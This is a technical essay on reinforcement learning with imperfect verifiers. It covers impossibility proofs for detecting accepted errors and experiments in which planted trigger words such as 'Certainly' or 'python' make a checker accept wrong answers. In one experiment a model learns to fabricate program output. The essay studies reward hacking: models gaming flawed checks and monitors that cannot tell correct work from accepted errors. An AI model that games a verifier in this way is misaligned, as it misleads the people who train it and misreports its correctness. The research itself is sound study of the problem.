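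Smoothness is plausible for some verifiers but not others. A judge model may well treat two similar paragraphs with similar leniency. But the earlier checker, which accepts answers within 10% of 79.637, fails 71.6 and passes 71.7, although both are wrong and nearly equal. Triggers cause the same problem for judges. If adding one word makes a judge accept anything, two responses that differ only in that word have very different error rates.

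Other methods assume more about how the examples arise. Yao and colleagues suppose that the true label helps to generate the example, as the digit on a house number helps to determine the photograph, so the distribution of examples carries information about the labels. They acknowledge that this may reveal two clusters without revealing which class each one is. Among responses to a mathematics problem, the clusters might even separate algebraic from numerical solutions rather than right from wrong. Li, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise*, divide each example into a part that determines the true label and a part that influences the labelling errors. They prove that a causal version of the transition matrix is identifiable if one can recover the part that influences the errors. For a judge model, this would mean separating the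 mathematics in a response from whatever in its wording affects the verdict, and doing that reliably would require already knowing much of what the method is meant to find out.

### Three independent checks

Another way to get more information is to check each response several times with separate verifiers. Joseph Kruskal's theorem, from the 1970s, gives a condition under which this works. Suppose that a hidden variable takes K values, all with positive probability, and that an observer sees p other variables which are independent of each other once the hidden one is fixed. For each observed variable, write a matrix with one row for each hidden value, containing the probabilities of its outcomes. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number r such that every set of r rows is linearly independent. The theorem guarantees that the observations determine all the matrices, up to a relabelling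 of the hidden values, if

sum of the Kruskal ranks ≥ 2K + p − 1.

Correctness has K = 2 values. A checker's matrix has rank 2 if the checker accepts correct and incorrect responses at different rates, that is, if its J is not zero. The ranks of three such checkers sum to 6, which meets the theorem's minimum of 6, but the ranks of two sum to 4, below the minimum of 5. Liu and colleagues conclude that three independent and identically distributed noisy labels are necessary and sufficient to identify the transition matrix at a given example.

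The worked example below shows why two checks are not enough. In each row, the two checkers have the same error rates, and their errors are independent given whether the output is correct.

| Share of responses correct | ρ0 | ρ1 | Both of two checks accept | All of three checks accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 29% | 18.5% |
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 29% | 17.3% |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 29% | 19.7% |

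In all three cases both checkers reject 29% of responses and disagree on 42%, so paired verdicts cannot distinguish a policy that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 20% of the time, however many are collected. A third check can distinguish the cases, though telling 18.5% from 17.3% with any confidence takes several thousand responses. The theorem still allows the labels of the two groups to be swapped, but this does little harm because a developer who believes that the checkers are better than chance can tell which group is correct. *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* (2021) applies the same theorem to sets of labelers with different accuracies and finds that, under the paper's conditions, the accuracies are identifiable for all but a negligible set of parameter values.

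The theorem requires both hidden values to have positive probability, which makes it harder to use on verifiers. A single finished response is either correct or incorrect, so only one value has positive probability. If three independent checks each accept it 60% of the time, their verdicts fit a correct response with ρ1 = 0.4 and an incorrect one with ρ0 = 0.6 equally well, just as before. The developer therefore has to pool responses, some correct and some incorrect, and assume that each checker's error rates are constant within the pool. Pools can be small, such as all responses to one prompt that use the same method, but the noisy-channel model has to hold within each one.

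### Judges that share mistakes

The checks must also be independent given whether the output is correct, which is unlikely for judge models. Judges trained on much the same text may accept the same wrong arguments, and if the developer gives them all the same faulty reference answer, they will tend to make the same mistake on that problem.

Shared mistakes can bias the estimate as well as make it less precise. Suppose that 50 of 100 responses are correct, 20 are wrong but look right, and 30 are plainly wrong. Three judges each accept 90% of the responses that look right, whether or not they are, and 10% of those that are plainly wrong, and their verdicts are otherwise independent. The pattern of verdicts then exactly matches that of three independent judges with ρ0 = ρ1 = 0.1 and a policy that is right 70% of the time, so Kruskal's method would return those values. But the policy is right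 only 50% of the time, and the judges' false-positive rate is (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30)/50, or 42%. The method has identified the responses that look right to the judges. Its model fits the data perfectly, so the mistake can't be detected from the verdicts, and adding judges of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

Running one deterministic checker three times is the extreme case. The three verdicts always agree, so the method concludes that the checker is perfect.

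How far real judges share their mistakes is an empirical question. Moya and colleagues cite a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues on ensembles of reward models, which are learned scorers that play a similar role to judges. According to its title, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", as one would expect if the members shared some errors but not all. Checks that work in different ways, such as running a program and having a judge read it, are more plausibly independent than three judges, but they can still fail together when the task statement is ambiguous.

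### Ignoring the noise

If the error pattern is out of reach, a learner could simply treat the verdicts as true. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove that for classification, in the worst case, hardly anything does better. They measure how much a noisy label reveals about the true one at each example by its relative signal strength. With two labels this is

max{(a − ½)/(c − ½), 0}.

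If the verifier accepts a response with probability 0.6, the signal strength is 0.2 when the response is certainly correct. When the response is certainly incorrect, the signal strength is 0, because the more likely verdict, acceptance, is wrong.

Let ε be the largest share of examples on which the signal may be weak or absent. Zhu and colleagues show that for any learning method trained only on noisy labels, there is a problem of this kind on which its error exceeds the best possible by at least ε/2, even with unlimited data. A method that simply fits the noisy labels exceeds the best possible error by at most ε, plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. For a deterministic verifier, ε is the share of responses it misjudges. If that share is 10%, no method can guarantee an excess error below 5%, while treating every verdict as correct guarantees at most about 10% with enough data. The two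 bounds differ by a factor of two because a learner could have information about where the labels are unreliable and guess at random there.

This is weak support for training a policy on raw verdicts. Zhu and colleagues average the error over a fixed distribution of examples, the same in training and testing. In reinforcement learning, the examples are the policy's own responses, so their distribution changes as the policy learns.

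### Two opposite truths behind one training record

Moya and colleagues prove three impossibility results for reinforcement learning itself. They assume a deterministic verifier with no false negatives, so every rejected response is incorrect and only the accepted responses are in doubt. An assignment labels each possible response correct or incorrect, and it is compatible with the verifier if it labels every rejected response incorrect. With ten distinct accepted responses, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, compatible assignments. The training record is the full one described in the previous section, plus anything computable from it.

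By Proposition 4.1, an alarm that uses only the training record goes off exactly as often when some accepted responses are errors as when all of them are correct. If the same training procedure is run under one assignment of each kind, with the same starting model and random draws, both runs sample the same first response and get the same verdict. They therefore make the same update and sample the same second response. By induction, their whole records are identical. An alarm that catches 90% of the runs with accepted errors therefore also raises a false alarm in 90% of the runs without them.

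Proposition 4.2 concerns identifying accepted errors. Suppose the developer already knows that such errors exist and wants to know whether a particular accepted response is one. Take any assignment that gives the policy some probability of both correct responses and accepted errors, then reverse the label of every accepted response and leave the rejected ones alone. The reversed assignment is also compatible with the verifier and also contains accepted errors, so the developer can't rule it out. The two assignments produce the same record but give the response in question opposite labels. Any prediction is right under one and wrong under the other, so the two error probabilities add up to 1, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

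It might be possible to reduce accepted errors without finding them all, so Proposition 4.3 addresses control. Moya and colleagues call control selective if it lowers the probability of accepted errors without lowering that of correct responses. As the previous section explained, no controller that corrects the updates using the record alone can guarantee this. Suppose a corrected update lowers the probability of one group of accepted responses by two points and raises that of the other by one. If the first group contains the errors, control is selective. If the second group contains them, the same update has lowered the probability of correct responses by two points and raised that of errors by one. The controller cannot be selective in both cases, and this conflict arises at the start of training, provided that the initial policy gives both groups some probability. Making random choices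 does not help the controller, because they carry no information about which group contains the errors.

The same argument covers the KL penalty, which depends only on the policy and the starting model. The penalty limits how far the probability of an accepted error can move, but not whether it rises or falls. Moya and colleagues show that under exact gradient ascent from the starting model, the KL divergence never exceeds (1 − p)/β, where p is the initial acceptance rate and β is the weight of the penalty. The probability of an accepted error can then change by at most the square root of half that divergence. If p is 50% and β is 10, the change is at most 16 percentage points. If β is 0.1, the bound exceeds 100 points and rules nothing out.

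Assuming no false negatives gives the monitor and the controller extra information, because they can trust every rejection. Without that assumption, rejected responses are also in doubt, so the set of compatible assignments grows. The larger set still contains the pairs on which the proofs rely.

### Corrupted rewards in general

An older theorem reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning in general. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models an agent that moves between states and sees, in each one, a reward that may differ from the true reward. The rule that turns true rewards into observed ones, called the corruption function, can differ from state to state, so this "channel" is far more general than the noisy-channel model. The paper measures an agent by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best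 possible policy.

Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that when the true rewards and the corruption function could be anything, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have. The proof again reverses the true rewards, replacing each reward r, which lies between 0 and 1, with 1 − r, and changes the corruption function so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to a constant, so it can't do well in both.

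The theorem is easy to check for a single choice between an accepted response and a rejected one. If exactly one of them is correct and the verdicts may be right or reversed, always choosing the accepted response has a worst-case regret of 1, while tossing a coin has a worst-case regret of ½, the lowest possible. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a household robot that gets its maximum reward by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits the sensor. The robot cannot determine from the rewards alone whether the false reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes.

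Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is unsurprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. This objection applies less to the propositions of Moya and colleagues, which assume that every rejection is correct and still find ambiguity among the accepted responses. The propositions claim less in other respects, since they rule out a guarantee about the direction of each update but do not bound the total loss.

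To get positive results, Everitt and colleagues assume that designers have made certain states safe from corruption and that at most a fixed number of the others are corrupt. For a verifier, the safe states might be problems with formally checked proofs. Even under these assumptions, they show that agents that use Bayesian reasoning to compensate for corruption can suffer nearly the maximum regret. They reject the further assumption that observed and true rewards are always close, because all their examples violate it. A verifier also violates it when it accepts a wrong output, since the verdict is 1 and the true value is 0.

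### What prior knowledge can still do

These worst-case results rule out a guarantee that covers every compatible assignment, but Moya and colleagues state that a monitor may still succeed on particular tasks. Nobody who trains a model on arithmetic considers all 1,024 labellings of ten accepted answers equally likely. By Bayes' rule, if two assignments imply the same record, the record leaves their relative odds unchanged. A developer who initially gave one a 95% chance and the other 5% should hold the same odds after a million verdicts. Those prior beliefs still give the developer good grounds to act.

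The record of verdicts does reveal the verifier's acceptance rule, at least for the kinds of response the policy writes. With enough verdicts, a developer can learn that a judge accepts nearly every response that opens with a certain phrase. This becomes evidence of error when combined with a fact about the task, such as that adding the phrase cannot change whether the mathematics is right. Suppose adding it to a response raises the judge's acceptance rate on that response from 10% to 60%. If the response is incorrect, the false-positive rate rises from 10% to 60%; if it is correct, the false-negative rate falls from 90% to 40%. Either way, the judge's errors depend on the phrase. The developer also knows, without marking the response, that the judge is wrong at least 35% of the time, averaged over the versions with and without the phrase.

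Proposition 4.1 can also fail to apply when we know certain facts about the task. Suppose a problem has exactly one correct answer and the verifier accepts both 72 and 85. At least one of them must be wrong, so if the policy gives them 30% and 20% of the time, accepted errors make up at least 20% of its responses. This rules out the assignment in which every accepted response is correct, but it doesn't show whether 72, 85 or both are wrong, which we would need to know to correct the training.

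## Why does training move a policy toward accepted errors?

A developer who cannot tell which accepted responses are wrong cannot safely assume that they are too rare to matter, because correct responses are also rare on a hard prompt. Suppose a policy answers a prompt correctly 1% of the time, writes errors that the verifier accepts 2% of the time, and writes errors that the verifier rejects 97% of the time. The verifier is deterministic and accepts every correct response. Its false-positive rate is 2/99, or about 2%, and J is about 0.98, so it is nearly perfect by the standards of the noisy-channel model.

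### Reweighting what the policy already writes

Training with a KL penalty maximises the average verdict minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, π_ref, which is usually the starting model. If the policy could take any distribution at all, the best one would have a simple form. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation. Differentiate the objective with respect to the probability π(y) of one response, add a multiplier λ that keeps the probabilities summing to one, and set the result to zero:

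R̃(y) − β·(log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(R̃(y)/β).

The optimum multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, e^(1/β), leaves the probabilities of rejected responses unchanged, and then rescales them all to sum to one. The factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Each row below, after the first, shows a separate run that has fully converged at that β.

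| | Correct | Accepted errors | Rejected errors | ρ0 | J | Accuracy if ρ0 stayed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0% | 2.0% | 97.0% | 2.0% | 0.98 | 1.0% |
| β = 1 | 2.6% | 5.2% | 92.2% | 5.3% | 0.95 | 2.6% |
| β = 0.3 | 15.5% | 31.0% | 53.6% | 36.6% | 0.63 | 20.9% |
| β = 0.1 | 33.3% | 66.6% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.002 | 99.5% |

The last column comes from the noisy-channel model with its initial rates held fixed. Under that model, every incorrect response earns an average reward of 0.02, so at β = 0.1 the optimum multiplies the weight of correct responses by 22,000 and that of incorrect ones by 1.2. The two accounts agree at β = 1, where the policy has barely moved, but differ by 66 percentage points at β = 0.1. A developer who compared them only at β = 1 would find nothing wrong with the noisy-channel model.

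Training in this example does not favor accepted errors over correct responses. Both have a verdict of 1, so their probabilities grow by the same factor, and there are two accepted errors for every correct response in all four rows. The false-positive rate climbs from 2% to 99.8% because training removes nearly all the rejected errors, which made up most of its denominator at the start. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) proves more generally that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the starting model conditioned on acceptance, which he calls the filtered model. He treats the verifier as a judge of correctness, but the proof uses only the verdicts, so it also holds for a verifier that makes errors. Accuracy on a prompt therefore approaches the fraction of initially accepted responses that are correct, which is one third here.

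The KL penalty favours keeping the errors. A policy that always answered correctly would earn the maximum reward of 1, but its KL divergence from the starting model would be −log 0.01, or 4.6. The filtered model, which is right a third of the time, also earns 1, and its divergence is only −log 0.03, or 3.5. At β = 0.1, the penalised objective is therefore 0.54 for the always-correct policy and 0.65 for the filtered model.

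The example even fits Rad and colleagues' prediction that incorrect responses decline as long as J stays above zero. J is above zero in every row, and incorrect responses fall from 99% to 67%. The decline stops there because J approaches zero as the errors that the verifier rejects disappear.

How small β must be depends on the prompt. By Dymetman's formulas, this policy reaches 90% acceptance at a β of about 0.18, but 0.45 is enough on a prompt where the verifier accepts half the responses at the start. Accepted errors also lower accuracy more on some prompts than on others. If the policy starts out right half the time and writes accepted errors 2% of the time, accuracy can still approach 0.50/0.52, or 96%.

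### When accepted errors gain on correct responses

A real policy is limited to the distributions its parameters can produce, and changing those parameters to make one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others. Training can therefore raise or lower the ratio of accepted errors to correct responses. Moya and colleagues work out when this ratio rises, assuming a deterministic verifier with no false negatives and exact gradient ascent on the acceptance rate without a KL penalty.

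Write V for the probability of a correct response, H for that of an accepted error, and A = V + H for the acceptance rate. The accepted-error share is q = H/A. Each group of responses has an average score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability. Call these s_V for correct responses, s_H for accepted errors and s_N for rejected errors. The ratio H/V rises exactly when q does, and along the gradient g of the acceptance rate,

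d/dt log(H/V) = (s_H − s_V)·g.

The gradient itself can be written in two ways. Adding up the accepted groups gives g = A·[(1 − q)·s_V + q·s_H]. Since all probabilities sum to one, whatever the accepted groups gain the rejected one loses, so g = −(1 − A)·s_N as well. Multiply the expression for the accepted groups by 1 − A and the one for the rejected group by A, add them, and substitute:

d/dt log(H/V) = A(1 − A)·[(s_H − s_V)·(s_V − s_N) + q·|s_H − s_V|²].

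The accepted-error share grows if and only if the bracket is positive (Proposition 3.2). Moya and colleagues call accepted errors "hacks" and name the bracket's two terms "correctness-to-hack leakage" and "hack bias".

Accepted errors make up a fraction q of the rewarded examples, so that fraction of the reward gradient pushes the policy toward producing more of them. The hack bias is q·|s_H − s_V|², which is never negative and, for given scores, grows with q.

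Leakage is (s_H − s_V)·(s_V − s_N). Moving the parameters in the direction s_V − s_N favours correct responses over rejected ones. Leakage is positive if the same move also favours accepted errors over correct responses. Suppose a policy has one parameter, which controls how confident its wording is, and that rejected responses average 0 on some confidence scale, correct ones 1, and accepted errors 3. Raising the parameter favours correct responses over rejected ones, but it favours accepted errors even more. Leakage is (3 − 1)(1 − 0) = 2 and the bias is 4q, so the errors gain whatever their share.

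Leakage is negative, and protects correctness, when whatever separates correct responses from rejected ones also separates correct responses from accepted errors. If the accepted errors in the same example average 0.5 for confidence, leakage is −0.5 and the bias is 0.25q. Since q cannot exceed 1, the bias cannot offset the leakage, and the errors' share falls wherever it starts. In general, their share grows if q is above the threshold −leakage/|s_H − s_V|². The scores change during training, so a threshold that protects the policy at one step may not do so later.

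The three-parameter softmax policy used earlier for policies A and B has a leakage of −1 and a bias of 2q, so its threshold is one half. The hard prompt starts above the threshold, at q = 2/3. Its course can be calculated exactly because two quantities stay constant under gradient ascent: the sum of the three parameters, and the difference between e^(−θ) for correct responses and e^(−θ) for accepted errors, where θ is the group's parameter. Accuracy rises from 1% to a peak of 7.4%, when the verifier accepts 62% of responses. Accuracy then falls below 1% again and approaches zero, while acceptance approaches 100% and the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from two thirds at the start to nearly all.

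The result reverses if the same 2% consists of twenty different wrong answers, each with a probability of 0.1% and its own parameter. The initial ρ0 is still 2% and J is still 0.98, but each wrong answer is now rarer than the correct one. The bracket falls from +0.33 to −0.30, and accuracy approaches 100%. The most common accepted answer comes to dominate, as the most common correct mode did in Rad and colleagues' analysis of GRPO. The update treats an error that the verifier always accepts as another correct mode, so that error can come to dominate in the same way. The outcome therefore depends on how common the most frequent accepted error is compared with the most frequent correct response, which no average error rate measures.

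The pressure to concentrate comes from maximising average reward, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues. A KL penalty counteracts this pressure without removing it. The paper's remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, which drives the policy toward probabilities proportional to reward. This would stop one accepted answer from crowding out the rest, but it would not favour correct answers over accepted errors, since both get the same reward.

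A KL penalty would pull the three-parameter policy back toward the original ratio of two to one, because that ratio holds at the penalised optimum. But a model with limited capacity may be unable to reach that optimum. Dymetman shows this with a toy model that writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. The verifier accepts the 9 of 27 sequences whose first and last tokens match. The model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it cannot check the last token against the first. At β = 0.2, training puts 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout, and at β = 0.1 it puts 97% on just one of them. The filtered model would give the other six accepted sequences about 49% in total.

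The surviving sequences are those the model can produce reliably. The same pressure would favour a stock phrase that satisfies a judge over a valid proof if the phrase is easier to produce reliably, but it would favour correct responses if the accepted errors were harder to reproduce. Dymetman presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. He also reports that exact gradient descent still collapses at small β when the toy model is flexible enough to represent the filtered model, so limited capacity is not the only cause.

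### When accuracy falls

A growing share of accepted errors does not by itself mean falling accuracy. On the hard prompt q rises from the first step, yet accuracy improves sevenfold before it turns. Differentiating V = A(1 − q) separates the two effects:

dV/dt = (1 − q)·dA/dt − A·dq/dt.

Rising acceptance adds correctness at the rate (1 − q)·dA/dt, and the shift toward errors removes it at the rate A·dq/dt. By Proposition 3.1 of Moya and colleagues, reward rises and correctness falls between some two moments of a run if and only if the loss rate exceeds the gain rate at some instant. Policy B met this condition.

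If the loss exceeds the gain at some instant, correctness V is falling, so the parameters must be moving. Gradient ascent moves them only when g is not zero, and acceptance then rises at the rate |g|². Reward therefore rises and correctness falls over a short interval around that instant. Conversely, if correctness is lower at the later of two moments, it must have been falling at some point between them. Under exact gradient ascent, then, a fall in correctness always comes with a rise in reward, so the reward curve does not reveal the fall.

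Moya and colleagues tested this in contextual bandits, which are simulated problems that each involve a single decision. When accepted errors were 10% of accepted responses at the start, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The three-parameter policy has a threshold of one half, so its correctness would not have declined when training started at 30%. The bandit policies have different thresholds because they represent responses by shared features.

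They also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt included as a hint a wrong answer whose last two digits were right. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from demonstrations that were 30% correct, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected errors. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its responses on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. If the model had matched its demonstrations at the start, reweighting alone would have left accuracy near 50%. The experiment suggests that the ratio between correct responses and accepted errors can shift a long way in a real network under ordinary sampled training. But the researchers had put an error in every prompt and taught the model to copy it, so the size of the shift is weak evidence about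 ordinary tasks.

### Hackable rewards

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a pair of reward functions as hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in strictly opposite orders. The proposition uses this definition with the verdict as one reward and true correctness as the other.

If the error rates are fixed and J is above zero, the verifier is unhackable. A policy's average verdict is ρ0 + J·V, which increases linearly with accuracy, so the more accurate of any two policies always has the higher expected reward. This guarantee is stronger than the one about gradients because it covers every pair of policies, however far apart.

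When a verifier's errors depend on the response, it is no longer guaranteed to rank policies by accuracy. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer. One policy is right 40% of the time and otherwise makes errors that the verifier rejects, while another is right 30% of the time and otherwise makes errors that it accepts. Their average verdicts are 40% and 100%, so the verifier ranks the less accurate policy higher. This can happen even if the verifier accepts one error only slightly more often than another. Suppose a judge accepts one wrong answer 12% of the time and another 10% of the time. A policy that always gives the first has an expected verdict of 12%. A policy that gives the second 99% of the time and a correct answer 1% of the time is more accurate, but its expected verdict is at most 10.9%. A similar argument applies when the verifier accepts some correct responses more often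 than others.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards that each distinguish between some policies are unhackable only if they order all policies identically. For a single prompt, this means that a verifier better than chance is unhackable only if it accepts every correct response at one rate and every incorrect response at another, as in the noisy-channel model. They also show that considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not remove this restriction. Non-trivial exceptions always exist for finite sets of policies, but gradient ascent moves through a continuous set.

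However, Skalse and colleagues describe their definition of hackability as arguably too strict and say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Under this definition, a verifier that accepts correct fractions but rejects correct decimals is hackable, because it scores a policy that always gives correct decimals below one that gives correct fractions half the time. Training against that verifier would mostly change the policy's notation. The definition requires only that a misranked pair of policies exist, while Proposition 3.1 gives the conditions under which gradient ascent passes through one.

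*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as optimisation that leaves a policy with a lower true reward than it started with. On the hard prompt, the three-parameter run begins to hack only when accuracy drops back below 1% by this definition, rather than at its 7.4% peak, as it does by the standard of Moya and colleagues. The KL-regularised optimum does not count as hacking, because accuracy rose from 1% to 33%. A test that compares a model only with its starting point would therefore record a success, even though a perfect verifier at the same β would have produced 99.6%.

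### Few errors before training, many after

Developers usually assess a verifier on a sample of responses collected before training. On the hard prompt, the verifier would misjudge 2% of the responses in such a sample. After training at β = 0.1, it misjudges 67%.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) study this gap for learned reward models in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They prove that a sufficiently low error on the data distribution guarantees low regret, meaning that the policy loses little true reward compared with the best policy. But for any fixed level of error, some data distributions allow a reward model to meet it and still produce a policy with high regret, because optimisation moves the policy away from the distribution on which the error was low. They find similar problems when training includes a regularisation penalty.

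On the hard prompt, the policy starts with 1% correct responses. Accuracy under reweighting then approaches 0.01/(0.01 + ε), where ε is the initial frequency of accepted errors. For accuracy to reach 90%, ε must be at most about one response in 900. Finding no accepted errors in a few hundred responses would therefore not establish that the verifier is good enough. Accuracy depends on how common accepted errors are relative to correct responses on the same prompt, so a test set of mostly easy prompts can make a verifier seem safer than it is.

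### What the mechanism requires

An accepted error influences training only if the policy can reach it, samples it, and gains probability for it from the update.

A policy can reach an accepted error only if it gives that error some probability. The KL-regularised optimum has π_ref(y) as a factor, so a response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whether it is right or wrong. In practice, language models give nearly every text some tiny probability, so the main obstacle is usually that the response is too unlikely to be sampled during training.

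The exact gradient includes every possible response, but a real run includes only those sampled from the policy. The main experiments of Egashira and colleagues used 256 responses per step for 500 steps, or 128,000 in all. In such a run, a trigger with a constant probability of one in a million would have about a 12% chance of appearing at all, while one with a probability of one in ten thousand would appear about 13 times. On the hard prompt, a group of eight responses contains no accepted response 78% of the time, and the prompt then contributes nothing to the policy gradient. The first accepted response has a two-thirds chance of being an error, in which case the update makes similar responses more likely before the policy has been rewarded for any correct answer.

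Finally, the update has to raise the error's probability overall. Acceptance alone may not do this, because the rest of the batch also changes the same parameters. Egashira and colleagues found that rare trigger phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers became rarer during training, although the verifier accepted every response that contained them. The growth condition may explain this. When errors are a small part of what the verifier accepts, hack bias is small and leakage determines the outcome, so a trigger that goes with behaviour unlike correct work can become less likely. Reinforcement also ends once the verifier accepts every response in a group, since all advantages are then zero. If most of those responses are wrong, the verdicts will not correct the policy.

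### Selecting old errors and learning new ones

The reweighting on the hard prompt is selection, because the policy already made every error that it ends up making, and training only changed how often it made them. In learned exploitation, the policy comes to write accepted errors that it practically never wrote before, because rewarded responses share features and the update strengthens those features in new combinations. Moya and colleagues refer to experiments of both kinds. In one, models that were supposed to infer a general rule from labelled examples learned to list each example's label instead. In another, reinforcement learning amplified habits that the models had acquired in earlier fine-tuning.

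Selection is the easier of the two to predict. A developer can sample responses from the starting model, keep those that the verifier accepts, and mark them by hand. On the hard prompt, 10,000 samples would yield about 300 accepted responses, about 200 of them wrong, so pure reweighting would give an accuracy of about one third. If the trained model does much worse, either some accepted errors have displaced the correct responses or the policy has learned new errors. Comparing the kinds of error before and after training helps to distinguish these cases. Experiments on programming tasks provide some evidence of selection.

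The boundary between them is not sharp, because an error that seems new may only have been too rare to sample. Selection can also make such errors common enough to sample. Suppose a trigger appears once in a million responses at the start, but once in a thousand among responses written in a certain confident style. If training makes that style universal because the judge scores it highly, the trigger will appear about once every four steps at 256 responses per step, and the verifier can begin to reinforce it. At the start, the style can make up at most one response in a thousand, so a sample of 10,000 would contain at most about ten examples of the style and almost certainly none of the trigger.

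## What happens when output-dependent errors are planted on purpose?

Researchers using a real verifier don't know in advance which responses will trigger an error, and they have to mark responses by hand to find out. Some have therefore taken a verifier that makes no mistakes on a task and added a known error to it, so that they can compare its verdicts with true correctness throughout training. Egashira and colleagues ran a long series of such experiments on sums like the earlier 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756.

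The sums come from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates problems together with their answers. Each one adds and subtracts three to six decimal numbers. Egashira and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, neither of which had been trained to follow instructions. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with four responses to each of 64 new problems per step. They measured true correctness by exact comparison with the right answer. After 500 steps, they tested each policy on 500 further problems, with 16 responses to each.

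The random flips follow the noisy-channel model, while the other errors depend on the response. One pair of verifiers rejects correct answers depending on whether the response contains the LaTeX mark that opens a displayed formula. Another pair accepts wrong answers that are close enough to the true value, and a third pair accepts any response that contains a chosen keyword. The table gives the share of test responses that were correct.

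| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 20% of correct answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
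| Rejects correct answers without one | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the true value | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

### Delay

Egashira and colleagues call a run delayed if its accuracy stays below the clean run's but ends at a similar level. Qwen's runs with random flips fit this description, as all of them finished within 3.4 points of the clean run. The label fits OLMo less well, since it finished 13.5 points short when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. As in Rad and colleagues' experiments, the runs had a fixed length, so they cannot show whether the policy would have caught up.

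Output-dependent false negatives did little harm. A verifier whose only errors are false negatives never rewards a wrong answer, so its acceptance rate cannot exceed the policy's accuracy. The policy could still raise its reward by changing how it wrote correct answers. In the runs that penalised displayed formulas, the models first stopped writing them and then improved at arithmetic.

This held even for a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English. Its false-negative rate began close to 100%, which would leave almost no signal under a noisy-channel model. The rate fell quickly once the policy found responses that passed, which Qwen did by answering in Chinese. Qwen's accuracy then rose, though later than in the clean run.

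### Plateau and collapse

When the verifier accepted near misses, accuracy rose and then leveled off well below the clean result. By about step 50, the false-positive rate was nearly 100% because almost every wrong answer the policy still gave was close enough to pass. Nearly every group then contained only accepted responses, so its advantages were zero.

The keyword "Certainly" also produced a plateau, at 64.3% for Qwen. The policy could still solve the problems, but not reliably. Given 16 attempts at each problem, it got at least one right on 90% of them, against 91% for the policy trained with the clean verifier. The gain over the starting point is also smaller than it looks, because the untrained Qwen model scored 53.3% when the researchers sampled its responses less randomly, at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1.

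The keyword "python" caused Qwen's accuracy to collapse to 0.6%, and 16 attempts produced a correct answer on only 4% of problems. Both keywords earned the same reward but appear in different kinds of response. "Certainly" typically opens a worked solution, and the policy that learned to write it then worked through the sum step by step, mostly correctly. The policy that learned to write "python" produced a short program and then made up its output. For the sum above, which equals 79.637, it answered −33.054.

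These patterns held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, although the larger model trained for only 250 steps.

### Which triggers do the most damage?

Conditional advantage, introduced earlier as a measure of whether a trigger accompanies correct work, expresses the difference between the two keywords as a number. For a trigger t, it is

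C(t) = (1/|S_t|) · Σ A*(y), summed over the responses y in S_t,

where S_t is the set of sampled responses that contain t, and A*(y) is the advantage of y under a perfect verifier. In a group of four with one correct response, for example, the correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A phrase that occurs in the correct response and one of the wrong ones has a conditional advantage of 0.58 in that group. A phrase that occurs only in wrong responses has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

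To test whether this number predicts the outcome of training, Egashira and colleagues turned to trigrams, which are sequences of three tokens. They sampled 10,240 responses from the untrained model and kept the trigrams that occurred in 5% to 15% of them. After they removed those with symbols or numbers, 149 remained. Thirty had a positive conditional advantage, and the researchers trained a separate OLMo policy with each as the trigger. They did the same for a random quarter of the 119 with a negative one. The paper describes four of these runs in detail:

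| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

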